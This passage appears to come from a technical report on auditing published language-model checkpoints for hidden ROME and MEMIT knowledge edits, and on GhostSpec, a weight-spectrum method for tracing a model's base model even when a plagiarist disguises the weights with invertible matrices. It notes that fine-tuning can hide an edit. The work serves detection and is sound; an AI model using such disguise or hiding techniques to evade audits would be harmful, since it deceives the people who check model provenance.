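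For knowledge edits, the evaluation should also give the detection rate for each range of edit strength, including edits near and below the detection threshold, and cover MEMIT as well as ROME. The clean set needs at least 299 independent checkpoints to support a claimed false-positive rate of 1%. Computing time is a minor obstacle, since one spectral method discussed below processed an 8-billion-parameter model in 132 seconds on a single consumer graphics card, so 299 such models would take about 11 hours. Finding 299 independent models would be harder, because so many descend from a few families.

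### Using a flag to rank matrices

An error matters much less if a flag only decides where to look next. An investigator can sort a checkpoint's 96 MLP matrices by some statistic and inspect the top five, for example by shrinking a suspicious component, as described earlier. Sorting needs no cut-off, so the calculations above don't apply to it. Its usefulness depends on how often the edited matrix ranks in the top five, which anyone could measure by making test edits.

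Investigators can also use flags to choose which checkpoints to compare with their base models. In the earlier example with 5% false alarms, they would compare 5,085 checkpoints instead of 100,000 and would miss 10 of the 100 edits. The comparison removes the false alarms on untouched models, but it requires knowing the base model, which the publisher may not have named.

### GhostSpec and the search for the base model

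*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents GhostSpec, a method intended to determine from the weights alone whether one language model descends from another. It is based on the idea that fine-tuning leaves the large singular values almost unchanged. To check this on Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues normalised the singular values of the attention matrices and measured the mean squared difference between models. The difference from the original averaged 0.0002 for four fine-tuned versions and 0.0183 for four unrelated models.

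Comparing the matrices one by one is easy to defeat. A plagiarist can multiply the value matrix by an invertible matrix (suitably arranged by attention head) and the output matrix by its inverse. The model computes the same function as before, but the singular values of both matrices change. GhostSpec therefore uses products in which such changes cancel. If W_v becomes CW_v and W_o becomes W_oC⁻¹, then

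W_oC⁻¹ · CW_v = W_oW_v

so the product and its singular values stay the same. A similar product of the query and key matrices is also unaffected. An extended version of the paper, *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), gives the proofs and a test on a disguised copy of Llama-2-7B-chat. The products gave a similarity score of 0.976 and the separate matrices only 0.259.

The comparison of two models then runs in four steps:

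1. For each layer, compute the singular values of the two products.
2. For each pair of layers, one from each model, keep the leading values and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. How many to keep depends on how evenly the strength is spread. The distance between the layers is the mean squared difference, averaged over the two products.
3. Match the layers in order, with a penalty for skipping any, so that the average distance d along the path is as small as possible. This allows for models with added or deleted layers.
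4. Convert d to a similarity score, 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−1000(d − 0.00371))).

Identical spectra give d = 0 and a score of 0.976, the highest possible. The cut-off for "related" is a score of 0.85, or a distance of about 0.002 (own calculation). A simpler variant reduces each product to one average per layer and correlates the two models' sequences of averages.

The table shows some scores against Llama-2-7B.

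| Model | What was done to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning for conversation | 0.976 |
| Llemma-7B | Further training on mathematics | 0.953 |
| Pruned Llama-2-7B | 70% of weights removed, then retraining | 0.965 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Reduction to a much smaller model | 0.889 |
| OPT-6.7B | Unrelated | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unrelated | 0.000 |

GhostSpec reached an F1 of 0.987 over 55 pairs, and the simpler variant reached 0.973. The best of the four competing methods, which has to run the models on sample text, reached 0.961. These scores are consistent with one, two and three misclassified pairs respectively (own calculation). Wang and colleagues chose each method's cut-off to maximise F1 on these same pairs, so all the scores are somewhat inflated.

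The extended version improves on this by applying the same cut-offs to 12 new pairs from two sizes of Qwen2.5. Both variants classified all 12 correctly, but only four of the pairs were unrelated, and zero errors in four is compatible with an error rate on unrelated pairs of up to 53%. The simpler variant also nearly misclassified one unrelated model, which scored 0.6097 against a cut-off of 0.61.

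Independently developed models can score fairly high against each other. In a comparison of eight larger models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78, while Qwen2.5-14B and its own coding version scored 0.87, so the cut-off of 0.85 falls in a narrow gap. Wang and colleagues also included Pangu-Pro-MoE, whose origin was in public dispute. It scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with a fine-tuned version of that model. They call this a potential connection that needs further evidence, which seems right.

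GhostSpec suits a search for knowledge edits because it reads only the attention matrices. ROME changes only an MLP output matrix, so the edit does not change a checkpoint's score (own inference). The search is also quick. Processing an 8-billion-parameter model takes 132 seconds and is needed only once, and comparing two processed models of about 7 billion parameters takes about a quarter of a second. However, larger libraries produce more false matches. If the rate of 4 in 90 for He and colleagues' fingerprint carried over, a search through 500 unrelated base models with that fingerprint would return about 22 wrong ones. He and colleagues leave the risk of false matches in large registries for further study.

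A match identifies a model's family but not its exact parent, since Llama-2-7B and Vicuna get nearly the highest possible score. A model's name may not identify the version either. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined 40 randomly chosen Mistral 7B adapters from the hub. None declared version 0.3 as its base, and almost all declared version 0.1 or 0.2. An investigator who subtracts the wrong version will see differences in every matrix and may mistake them for heavy modification.

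The remedy is to subtract each candidate base model in the family from the checkpoint and keep the one that leaves the smallest difference. A ROME edit is then easy to see, unless the publisher also fine-tuned the model, since the changes from fine-tuning can hide the edit.
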